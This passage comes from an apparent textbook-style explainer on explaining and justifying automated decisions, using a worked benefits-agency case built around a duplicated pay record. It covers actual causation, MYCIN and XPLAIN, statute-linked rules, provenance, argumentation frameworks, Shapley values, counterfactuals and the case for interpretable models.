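| Income used in the formula | Hold | Payment |
|---|---|---|
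| 2,800 | Yes | 0 |
| 1,400 | Yes | 0 |
| 2,800 | No | 60 |
| 1,400 | No | 480 |

Correcting only the income figure leaves the payment at 0, and lifting only the hold raises it to 60, so neither change gives the claimant 480. By the but-for test, neither the wrong figure nor the hold caused the underpayment, although nothing else in the program reduced the payment. The test fails because either fault was enough by itself to keep the payment below 480.

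The table also shows that the split between 420 and 60 reflects the order in which the program ran. The hold alone would have cost the claimant all 480.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a fix in the early 2000s, and Halpern published a simpler version in 2015. It lets an investigator change several things together. Changing both the income figure and the hold restores the 480, so the two together caused the shortfall, and each is part of the cause.

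It also lets the investigator keep other facts fixed as they really were. Suppose a clerk would have stopped a payment in the morning if the fraud program had not stopped it overnight. The payment would have been stopped even without the program's hold, so the hold fails the but-for test. But the clerk did nothing, and if the investigator keeps that fact fixed and removes the hold, the payment goes out. The hold is therefore the cause, as most people would say.

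The formal definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value from the others or from the starting conditions. *X* stands for one or more variables with actual values *x*, and φ (phi) for the outcome. *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if:

1. *X* = *x* and φ are both true in the actual case.
2. There is a set of other variables *W*, possibly empty, and some alternative values *x′*, such that φ becomes false when we set *X* to *x′* and hold *W* at its actual values.
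3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

When *W* is empty and *X* is a single variable, condition 2 is the but-for test. Condition 3 keeps irrelevant facts, such as the claimant's address, out of the cause.

For the March payment, let *D* be 1 if the duplicate arrives and 0 if it does not. *F* is the income figure in the formula, *H* is 1 if there is a hold, and *P* is the payment:

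*F* = 1,400 × (1 + *D*)

*H* = *D*

*P* = (1 − *H*) × (600 − 0.30 × (*F* − 1,000))

The outcome φ is *P* < 480. Setting *D* to 0 changes *F* to 1,400, *H* to 0 and *P* to 480, so the duplicate is a cause by itself. Setting *F* to 1,400 and *H* to 0 also changes *P* to 480, but changing only one of them does not, so *F* = 2,800 and *H* = 1 form a joint cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, either value would count as a cause on its own. This difference matters little for an explanation, which should include both values either way.

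What counts as a cause also depends on the exact question. The hold explains why the claimant got 0 rather than 60, and the wrong income figure explains why the formula gave 60 rather than 480. The claimant asked why they got 0 rather than 480, and the duplicate record explains that.

The definition's answers are only as good as the model, and somebody who left the clerk out of the model would never consider what the clerk might have done. The number of possible sets *W* doubles with every added variable, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. An agency would do better to slice first and test the few steps that remain.

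### Systems with many parts

The cases described so far involve one organisation with one program and one trace. In a car or a large agency, the relevant events may be spread across several systems, each with its own data.

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a general design called MAB-EX, for monitor, analyse, build and explain. The system monitors its own data and surroundings and analyses them to detect when something needs explaining, because a person has asked or because the behaviour is unusual. It then builds an explanation from a model that connects events to their causes, and presents it in a form that suits the recipient.

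In the MAB-EX example, a driver has to stop at roadworks although the lane ahead looks clear. Another car is coming through the narrow section, and an emergency vehicle has registered to pass. Either would have been enough to stop the driver, so a system relying on the but-for test would have reported neither. MAB-EX avoids this because its designers attach a reason to each rule, and the system reports the reason for every rule that applied. It can also search earlier states to answer a follow-up question, such as why the emergency vehicle has priority.

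MAB-EX is a design sketch, and Blumreiter and colleagues did not test it on users. Its weak point is the model of causes. If engineers write this model by hand, it covers only events they anticipated. A benefits agency's engineers might well include "income rose" as a reason for a lower payment but not a pay record arriving twice. If a record did arrive twice, the system would wrongly tell the claimant that their income had risen. The proposal includes a component that learns about new behaviour, but that helps only if something first reveals that the existing explanation is wrong.

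Gilpin describes an architecture for handling conflicting outputs from a system's parts. A monitor uses common-sense rules to check whether each part's output is reasonable, and records its reasons in a shared format. A separate program, the synthesizer, compares the reasons. When they conflict, it uses a ranked list of priorities, with passenger safety first, to decide which part's output to discount.

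Gilpin tried this on a simulation of the 2018 Uber crash. In the real crash, the car's vision system had classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. The monitor flagged these changing labels as unreasonable. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, consistently detected a large moving object. The synthesizer discounted the labels, relied on the lidar data and recommended that the car veer and slow down. The simulator could not show a person walking a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data to allow for the bicycle and entered the changing labels by hand. The result shows that the reasoning works on data resembling the crash, but not that it would have worked in the car.

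Gilpin also took a public set of driving data, scrambled the labels or sizes of about half the objects in each frame, and measured how well the system detected the errors:

| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every part's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one part | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Synthesizer with the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

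Comparing the parts clearly helped, especially in reducing missed errors. But the experiment tested whether the system noticed planted mistakes, not whether its explanations identified the true causes of a failure. People also had to set the priorities by hand. Gilpin (2023), in *Accountability Layers*, adds that people have no way to correct a machine's explanation when it is wrong, and proposes building explanations in layers that people can annotate.

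The benefits agency's two programs also treated the same income figure inconsistently. The payment program treated an income of 2,800 as correct and cut the payment, while the same figure raised the fraud score enough to stop the payment altogether. The agency had no reason to place the hold if it trusted the figure, and should have checked the figure before using it in the formula if it didn't. A simple comparison of the two programs' outputs could have sent the case to an official before the claimant missed a payment.

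### Where to stop

The search for causes has no natural end. The claimant would have received 480 if the payroll feed had delivered P-881 once, if the program had not added up every record it received, or if a programmer had written a check for repeated numbers. The feed, the program and the missing check are each a but-for cause. So is the claimant's job, since without it the program would have had no pay to count twice.

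Zeller faces the same choice with the compiler. Deleting "+1.0" from the program stops the crash, but it isn't the right repair. Adding 1.0 is valid, and the compiler should accept valid input, so the compiler is at fault. In the benefits case, the faulty input comes from outside, which suggests the feed is at fault. But feeds often repeat messages after a lost connection, and a payment program should handle that. An experiment can establish that each change would have restored the payment, but deciding which change somebody should have made requires a standard for what each part was supposed to do.

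Such a standard matters most for missing safeguards, because they leave nothing in the trace. An engineer can add a duplicate check to a copy of the program, rerun March and get 480, which proves that the check would have prevented the loss. But so would many other steps the agency did not take, such as phoning every claimant before changing a payment. The missing check belongs in the explanation because each record has an identifying number, and ignoring that number defeats its purpose.

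How far back to go also depends on what the person asking can do with the answer. The claimant can stop at the duplicate record, because they can compare it with a payslip and ask the agency to correct it. The agency's engineers need to continue to the missing check, or the same thing will happen to somebody else. If the agency wants to recover its costs from the payroll company, it must also check that company's records to find out why P-881 arrived twice.

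## Justifying a decision by its rule and purpose

Suppose a second claimant has two jobs and earns 1,400 from each. The payment program reads two pay records, adds them to get 2,800 and calculates a payment of 60, which is correct. The program followed the same steps to calculate the first claimant's payment of 60, but that payment is wrong. An engineer who traced both payments through the program would describe them accurately and in almost the same way.

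The difference is that the rule is meant to reduce support according to what people earn, and the first claimant earned 1,400 only once. A justification therefore has to name the rule and its purpose, and show that the rule applies to the facts of the case. The builders of early medical systems found that ordinary program code contains little of this.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. It stored medical knowledge as if-then rules, each with a degree of certainty. Under one rule, round bacteria with a "gram-negative" result on a standard staining test were probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1.

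The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude something about identity, then treated the conditions of those rules as new goals. It pursued each goal by trying more rules or asking the doctor, and saved a tree of its goals and the rules it tried for each. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that WHY moved up this tree from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to whatever had established it.

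In one sample consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brought up the next goal, identifying the organism.

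The doctor then asked HOW the program had reached its conclusion about the oxygen, and it cited rule 27. When the doctor asked the same question about the gram stain, the program answered "You said so" and gave the number of the doctor's earlier reply. This answer is useful in a dispute because it separates what the program worked out from what somebody told it.

WHY and HOW did not cover everything MYCIN did. Preece notes that ordinary program code produced the lists of recommended drugs, and that this code played no part in MYCIN's explanations.

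### What the rules left out

William Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students MYCIN's rules, which looked like good teaching material. He reports disappointing results in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could display this rule but not the reason for it.

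The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without that information, so nobody had put it in. The program answered WHY only by naming the rule that needed a fact and the goal that the rule served.

Knowing a rule's purpose also helps a person judge when to make an exception. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth may decide to accept that risk if a child could otherwise die. Without knowing the purpose, the doctor could not weigh the two risks.

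Clancey found that different rules needed different kinds of justification. For some, it was enough to state the definition or everyday fact they rested on, such as that male patients are not pregnant. Rules about causes needed more explanation, and it was hard to know where to stop, because an account of tetracycline could continue down to chemical bonds. Clancey's solution was to connect each rule to an idea the listener already had. People accept "tetracycline discolours the teeth" as a justification because they already know that drugs can have unwanted effects on the body.

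To show how this might work, Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. Clancey does not report testing whether these explanations helped students.

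Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical justification. It tried rules in the order people had entered them, which was often the only reason it considered one disease before another. Its certainty numbers were also hard to justify, because they mixed how likely a disease was with how important it was not to miss it. A doctor who saw 0.4 could not tell how much of that number came from each factor.

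### Keeping the reasons used to build a program

Swartout (1983) points out that a cook can follow a recipe successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder. A program can likewise work without containing the reasons for its steps. *XPLAIN* addressed this by having a computer write the program and save its reasoning as it went. The test case was an existing program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess.

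XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. The first contains medical facts, such as that low potassium and too much digitalis can each lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The second contains principles for using those facts. For example, the program should reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that can cause the same danger as the drug.

The program writer starts with the goal of giving digitalis and uses the principles to break it into smaller goals, until it reaches operations a computer can carry out. When it applies the principle about shared dangers, it searches the medical facts for matching conditions. It finds low potassium, high calcium and damaged heart muscle, and writes a dose reduction for each. It also saves the tree of goals and the principle behind each step.

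The saved tree allows much better answers. When a doctor asked the old program why it was asking for the calcium level, it replied that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN's answer to the same kind of question about potassium describes the danger that both low potassium and digitalis pose, and says the program will therefore reduce the digitalis dose if potassium is low.

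Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, warns that when a programmer writes an explanation by hand, people can later change the code without updating the text, so the explanation may no longer match what the program does. XPLAIN instead derives both the code and the explanation from the same principle.

Writing down the principles also exposed a medical error. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis, but the disease's effect did not add to the others in the way the new principle required. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of the drug, so the program should have handled it in a different calculation.

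There is little evidence that XPLAIN's answers satisfy doctors. Swartout ran informal trials in 1979 in which medical students and fellows questioned the old program, mainly to learn what they would ask. The case for the new answers rests on comparing sample answers. XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the old program, but not all of it. If a principle is wrong, XPLAIN will use it to write faulty code and then cite it to justify that code.

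### Tying rules to a statute

Software for a benefits agency has an easier starting point than medical software, because a legislature has already written down the rules. In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act into rules that a computer could run. Catala, a more recent programming language from France, lets lawyers and programmers place each piece of code directly beneath the passage of law it implements. Its developers used it to program French family benefits and found a bug in the official calculator.

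For the March payment, suppose the law contains these invented sections:

| Section | What it says | Does the March decision comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Support starts at 600 a month | Yes |
| 4 | Income is the pay a person received that month | No: the program used 2,800, but the claimant received 1,400 |
| 5 | Support falls by 30% of income above 1,000 | The rate is right, but the income is not |
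| 9 | The agency may hold a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | It has only the score |

Section 5 justifies the 30% rule. The rule's purpose might be to direct money to people with low incomes while still making work worthwhile, since people above the threshold keep 70% of any extra pay. A claimant may think 30% is too harsh, but that is a complaint about the law, which correcting the agency's records will not change.

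Section 4 does not justify the figure of 2,800, because the law counts pay that a person received, while the program counts pay records that the agency received. The two totals usually match, which is probably why nobody noticed the difference. A lawyer reading section 4 beside the line of code that adds up every record would have had a fair chance of spotting it.

Printing the label "income under section 4" beside the figure of 2,800 on the claimant's letter would not have helped, and the citation would have made the mistake look more official. To justify the figure, the agency must link the section to the facts that satisfy it, which here are the payments the claimant received. A list of those payments would show that there was only one, although the program had counted two.

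Section 9 shows the limits of this method. A program can test whether a score is above a cut-off, but deciding whether there are "reasonable grounds" requires judgment. A programmer who replaces those words with a number has made a legal decision, and the agency should record who made it and why.

### Justifications from provenance

The provenance graph, which links a decision to the data, people and activities behind it, can supply many of the facts a justification needs. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, used one to answer questions about loans. They worked with the UK's data protection regulator for three months, using the example of an invented lender whose machine-learning model estimated the chance that a borrower would not repay. The lender's system rejected applications when that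 chance was above 50%, approved them when it was 20% or below, and sent the rest to a loan officer.

In two workshops, the team listed questions that people might ask about a decision and sorted them into 13 categories. They wrote a template for each category they could support. One part of each template searches the provenance graph for the relevant facts, and the other puts them into sentences. If an applicant asks whether the decision was fully automated, the answer can name the officer who reviewed it and the documents the officer used.

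The demonstration handled eight of the 13 categories. It left out three about fairness and bias because people disagree on how to define those terms. The other two, on how the lender chose its procedures and how often it checked them, needed records of human work outside the program. Nobody tested whether applicants understood the answers.

The demonstration also gives each answer's legal basis below it. For the question about automation, this is the GDPR's article on solely automated decisions. The citation explains why the lender should answer the question but does not show that refusing the loan was right.

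In one of their sample cases, the model put the risk at about 35% and recommended approval, but the simulated officer rejected the loan. The published graph identifies the officer, the inputs and the lender's 2019 review policy, but it includes no reason for departing from the recommendation, so an applicant could not learn from it what justified the refusal.

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, a later paper by the same team, applied the approach to credit cards and school places and found that development could take as little as two hours per sentence of explanation. That figure covers engineering, but not deciding what the law requires or checking the result with users. The team chose fixed templates over generative AI because a legally required explanation must be precise and must not mislead.

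### Objections and replies

A justification that lists only supporting reasons can look stronger than it is. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* suggests structuring the exchange between a person and a system as an argument. In an imagined example, an investigator asks a self-driving car why it did not stop for a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind and that no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator questions the second claim and eventually learns that the car had not recognised the pedestrian as human, because the person was carrying packages.

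Software can also work out which side of an argument is winning. Under a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out in 1995, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, and any argument it attacks falls. An argument also stands if everything attacking it has fallen. The dispute over the claimant's income would look like this:

| Argument | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. The formula should use 2,800, the total of the pay records | – | Falls |
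| B. The second record is a copy, so the income was 1,400 | A | Stands |
| C. Two payments of 1,400 could come from two jobs | B | Falls |
| D. Both records have the number P-881, so they describe one payment | C | Stands |

Nothing attacks D, so D stands and C falls. B then has no surviving attacker, so B stands and A falls. For the claimant with two jobs, the record numbers differ, so nobody can make argument D. C then stands, B falls, and the formula rightly uses 2,800.

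The method depends on which arguments people can enter. If the agency's database had discarded the record numbers, the first claimant would have lost to argument C. If the claimant had been unable to object, argument A would have gone unchallenged. The Post Office's Horizon system put sub-postmasters in that position because it had no button for disputing a shortfall.

### The hold needs its own reason

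The statute's 30% rule cannot justify withholding the last 60. The agency needs grounds under section 9 to do that, and its only ground is a score that rose because of the duplicate record. Once the agency corrects the income, it will no longer have that ground.

A suspected second wage would not have been a good reason to hold the 60 either, because the formula had already counted that wage. The hold would make sense only if the agency suspected something else, such as a false identity, and in that case it should have recorded that suspicion.

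### Reasons composed afterwards

Suppose the agency did not record its suspicion, and an official has to answer the claimant's letter. The official sees that the claimant moved house in March and writes that the agency held the payment because of a recent change of address. The move had nothing to do with the hold, although the explanation sounds sensible and a change of address might even be a lawful ground for a check.

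People, including experts, can sincerely invent such reasons, and so can language models. Clancey found that doctors often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or offered reasons slowly and tentatively. Medical students had long learned the phrase "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. The rule was sound, but research had discredited the phrase as an explanation. Clancey (1993) later concluded in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that people can find any number of rationalisations for or against a rule.

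If the software reran March with the old address, the hold would remain, which would show that the official's letter gave a false reason for it. Nobody can rerun an official's judgment this way, so it is more important to record people's reasons when they make a decision.

Before the agency decides any cases, it should record the section of the law behind each rule, the rule's purpose, who approved the program's version of the rule, and the date. XPLAIN does this most thoroughly because it generates its code from the principles it stores. A note that a programmer adds to finished code is weaker evidence, since it may describe what the programmer meant the code to do rather than what it does.

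Other reasons depend on the case, so the agency has to record them when it decides. The program should save which rule it applied and which facts met each condition, and an official who approves a hold should write down the grounds before the payment stops. If these entries go into a tamper-evident log and an outside auditor holds the latest fingerprint, nobody can add a better reason after a complaint without being detected. Winikoff also points out that a court may want to know what explanations a system gave earlier. Keeping every letter to the claimant would show whether the agency had changed its explanation.

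An agency may still find a good reason for a decision after making it. If it learns in May that the claimant did have a second job in March, it can use that fact to decide what it owes. But it should date the reason to May and admit that the original hold lacked grounds. American courts similarly judge a government agency's decision, in general, on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

Recording reasons early also has limits. An official can enter a false reason on the day of the decision, and a program can attach the same stock sentence to every hold. The agency's designers also could not have written a reason for counting one payment twice, because they never meant the program to do it. If the record shows what caused a decision but includes no reason approved beforehand, the agency should have a person review the decision before the payment stops.

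## Explaining decisions made by learned models

An official can justify the 30% reduction in the benefits case by citing section 5 of the law, but no such rule underlies the fraud score. To build a learned model, developers choose a general formula with blanks in it, and a fitting program fills the blanks with the numbers that best separate past frauds from past honest claims. Nobody chose those numbers for a purpose that the official could cite.

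Suppose that fitting produced this formula for the benefits agency:

*z* = −4 + 3 × (recorded income ÷ last month's income − 1) + number of recent moves

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The second line turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1, and the agency holds any payment that scores above 0.6. "Recent moves" are changes of address in the year to the end of February, so the claimant's move in March doesn't count, but two earlier ones do. With a recorded income of 2,800 and a February income of 1,400, *z* is −4 + 3 + 2 = 1. The score is 0.73, so the agency holds the payment.

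That accounts for all the arithmetic, but it gives no reason why a doubled income should count for 3 and a move for 1. Many models in use are also far larger, with hundreds of inputs or thousands of small decision trees, and few people would learn anything from a printout of one. Developers can instead divide the score among the inputs, look for a change to the inputs that would have altered the result, or build a model simple enough to read.

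### Dividing the score among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper in game theory on sharing the gains of a joint effort. It starts from a baseline case, switches the inputs one at a time to the claimant's values, and notes how much the score changes at each step. The result depends on the order of the switches, so the method averages over every possible order. For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

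φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the claimant's values and the rest have baseline values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

For a baseline with no change in income and no moves, the calculation needs four scores:

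| Income | Moves | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Doubled | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
| No change | 2 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Doubled | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |

Doubling the income adds 0.251 if it comes first and 0.612 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.43. The moves add 0.101 if they come first and 0.462 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.28. The two values sum to 0.71, exactly the gap between the claimant's score and the baseline.

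If the claimant had not moved, the score would fall by 0.46, from 0.73 to 0.27, which is more than the 0.28 attributed to the move. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, list mistaking the attribution for this drop among several misreadings that have appeared in published work. They also warn against treating attributions as facts about the world. The 0.28 describes the agency's formula and is not evidence that moving house is related to fraud.

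The numbers also depend on the baseline. In February the claimant had the same two moves on record but no change in income, and scored 0.12. With February as the baseline, income accounts for the entire increase of 0.61 and the moves for none of it. Both results are correct answers to different contrastive questions: why the claimant scored higher than a person with a steady income who had not moved, and why the claimant scored higher in March than in February. Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence a fault only when people hide the baseline or present one set of numbers as the only right one.

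The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs need four scores, and 20 need more than a million. A shortcut gives exact values quickly for models made of decision trees. For other models, programs usually test a random sample of input combinations, so the values can vary slightly from run to run.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Other attribution methods define a contribution differently. LIME tests many slightly altered versions of a case and fits a straight-line formula to the results. Gradient methods measure how steeply the score changes with each input at the case itself. For the fraud score, multiplying those slopes by each input's change from the baseline gives 0.59 for income and 0.39 for moves, compared with Shapley values of 0.43 and 0.28. The gradient values add up to 0.98, more than the whole score, because the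 curve is steeper at the claimant's position than along most of the path from the baseline.

Both methods at least rank income first, but with more inputs the rankings can differ too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, but they worried when two methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against someone.

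Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their models was a neural network that predicted the ratings of COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is an input. But on images, LIME and a Shapley method agreed closely when both divided the picture into the same regions. When the team showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the answers people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

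Explanation tools still disagree. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP, a widely used Shapley tool, shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall but agreed only weakly on the order. LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Small choices in preparing the data can also change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped one input, age, into bands. Depending on the setup, the SHAP values changed substantially in 45 to 94% of cases without any change in the predicted class, although the ranking of inputs hardly changed.

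Krishna and colleagues kept the model the same in each comparison and changed only the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tests whether different models that make the same prediction also get the same explanation. Thackshanaramana trained five models on each of 24 datasets, kept the cases where all five agreed, and compared their SHAP rankings in pairs. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On the COMPAS data, the main reason for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions in a tree-based model but age in logistic regression, the type of formula used in the agency's fraud score.

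Thackshanaramana also reports that 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three inputs, though this includes pairs where the third and fourth inputs merely swapped places. Only 8% of pairs had no top-three input in common.

If an equally accurate model would have flagged the same person for a different reason, the agency's explanation can still be true, because the agency has to account for the model it used. But the explanation is a weaker justification, because the agency cannot present moving twice as an established sign of fraud.

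*GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to how each one fills in absent inputs and how it handles inputs that act together. The fraud score shows the second problem. Alone, the doubled income adds 0.25 and the moves add 0.10, but together they add 0.71. The extra 0.36 comes from neither input alone, and Shapley's method splits it equally between them. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise checking that two methods use the same output, baseline and treatment of absent inputs, and that both have taken enough samples, before concluding that they really disagree.

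*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that the explanation methods agree more often. This makes it easier to choose between them, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. An agency would do better to choose and record its method and baseline before it decides any cases, which also stops staff from trying several and sending the most convenient explanation.

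### Finding a change that would have altered the result

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing up the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got one with £45,000. An ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. In symbols, for a person with inputs *x*, it is the *x′* that minimises

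distance(*x*, *x′*), subject to decision(*x′*) ≠ decision(*x*)

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a case that would have changed the model's decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Producing one doesn't require looking inside the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the changed case.

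For the March hold, all of these are true:

| Change | Score | Payment held? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded income of 2,520 instead of 2,800 | Just under 0.60 | No |
| One recent move instead of two | 0.50 | No |
| Recorded income of 1,400 instead of 2,800 | 0.12 | No |

Which change is smallest depends on how the programmer measures them. In raw units, one move is a much smaller change than 280 of income. In percentages, the income changes by 10% and the number of moves by 50%, so the income change is smaller. The claimant never hears about this technical choice, but it determines whether the letter mentions their income or their moves.

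Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, because the closest one isn't always the most helpful. Which ones help also depends on the person's goal. Someone hoping for a better result next time needs a change they can make, which rules out undoing a past move. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to test characteristics they cannot change, such as race or sex. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that testing these one by one is not enough. A hiring model might still reject an applicant if only their race or only their sex were changed, but accept them if both were. The number of combinations to test doubles with each characteristic added.

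### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that organisations making such decisions should use models that people can read, such as a short list of rules, instead of explaining complicated ones. A simple explanation that always matched a complicated model could replace it, so any simple explanation of a model that needs to be complicated must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, nobody can be sure that a particular person isn't in the other 10%.

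An explanation can also match a model's output and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that included race to approximate COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

This argument is strongest against approximations such as LIME's. Exact Shapley values, and counterfactuals checked by running the model, accurately describe the model, but only a small part of it.

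Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data with meaningful inputs, such as age or income. A model with three rules, based mainly on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more by studying the results and correcting the data.

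Newer figures are less clear-cut. In Thackshanaramana's experiments, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average, and the best tree-based model 82.7%. The difference is 35 extra mistakes in every 1,000 cases, too many for an agency to ignore. But all the models ran on default settings, while Rudin's claim is about models that people have refined after reading the results. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a small example in which the simpler model did better. On German loan data, a decision tree limited to three questions in a row was 73% accurate, compared with 68% for a tree with no limit. This is weak evidence too, because the paper includes the larger tree as an example of a model that fits its training data too closely, and approving every applicant would have been right 70% of the time.

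The gap in accuracy varies, so an agency should fit both kinds of model to its own data and measure it. A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting, because a readable model usually needs fewer inputs and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Rudin notes that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is about 73% with 130 entries and about 11% with 12, the number of criteria in SCHUFA's new credit score.

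The agency's fraud score is already a readable model. Any official can see that it only compares this month's income with last month's and counts moves. They can ask whether two changes of address should count as "reasonable grounds" for suspicion under section 9. They can also see that the formula never checks whether two pay records have the same number. But they cannot learn from the formula that the 2,800 is false.

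### True explanations of a wrong decision

The Shapley values and counterfactuals for the March hold are all *faithful*, meaning that they match what produced the score, but they cannot show whether the recorded inputs are true. Suppose the other claimant, who really does earn 1,400 from each of two jobs, started the second job in March and also had two recent moves. Both claimants would then have the same recorded inputs, and therefore the same score, Shapley values and counterfactuals, even though only the other claimant's record is true. No method that uses only the model and its recorded inputs can tell the two cases apart.

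The first claimant will probably notice the mistake if the agency's letter gives the recorded income as 2,800, but will not notice it if the letter says only that the payment would have gone through with one fewer move.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes the same point with an invented mortgage applicant, Aisha. A bank's system refuses her because her debts are too high for her income, but the figure on file is wrong. A counterfactual about that figure would reveal the error, since she could work out that her real debts are already low enough. But other counterfactuals are equally true, and she may not be given the useful one. The bank could find the error far more reliably by checking its record with her.

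Freiesleben and colleagues make a more general argument, which applies even when the data is right. They consider people who find an explanation odd because it conflicts with common sense. In their German loan data, a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. This seems odd because people wouldn't expect a lender to prefer the larger loan.

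Even so, the applicant has not shown that the refusal was wrong. Two almost identical applications should get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them, but its mistake could be accepting the imaginary one. Freiesleben and colleagues call this an error "somewhere" near the applicant. They prove that LIME and Anchors, which looks for conditions sufficient to fix a decision, can show at most that such an error exists. Since most models make errors somewhere, a lender has little reason to reverse one particular refusal.

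The fraud score is a harder case than any of theirs because its explanations don't look odd. The score rises with a bigger jump in income and with each move. A recorded income of 2,523 would have triggered the hold and 2,522 would not, but any cut-off separates nearly identical cases. The decision is still wrong, even though the claimant has nothing to object to in the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues limit their conclusion to errors of prediction and deliberately leave discrimination aside. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that if a hiring model would have offered an applicant an interview had they been white, this counterfactual alone can be sufficient grounds to contest the decision. The papers also differ in the evidence they require, since Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that should overturn a decision, while the other paper requires only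 enough to start a review. The odd loan refusal would reasonably meet the lower standard.

### What would be enough to lift the hold

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade decision-makers by their own standards. The most useful here is proof that an input was wrong, combined with the ability to run the model on other values, which they call what-if access. The claimant produces a payslip for 1,400, the agency reruns the model, and the score falls to 0.12. If the agency trusts its model, it has to accept that result and lift the hold.

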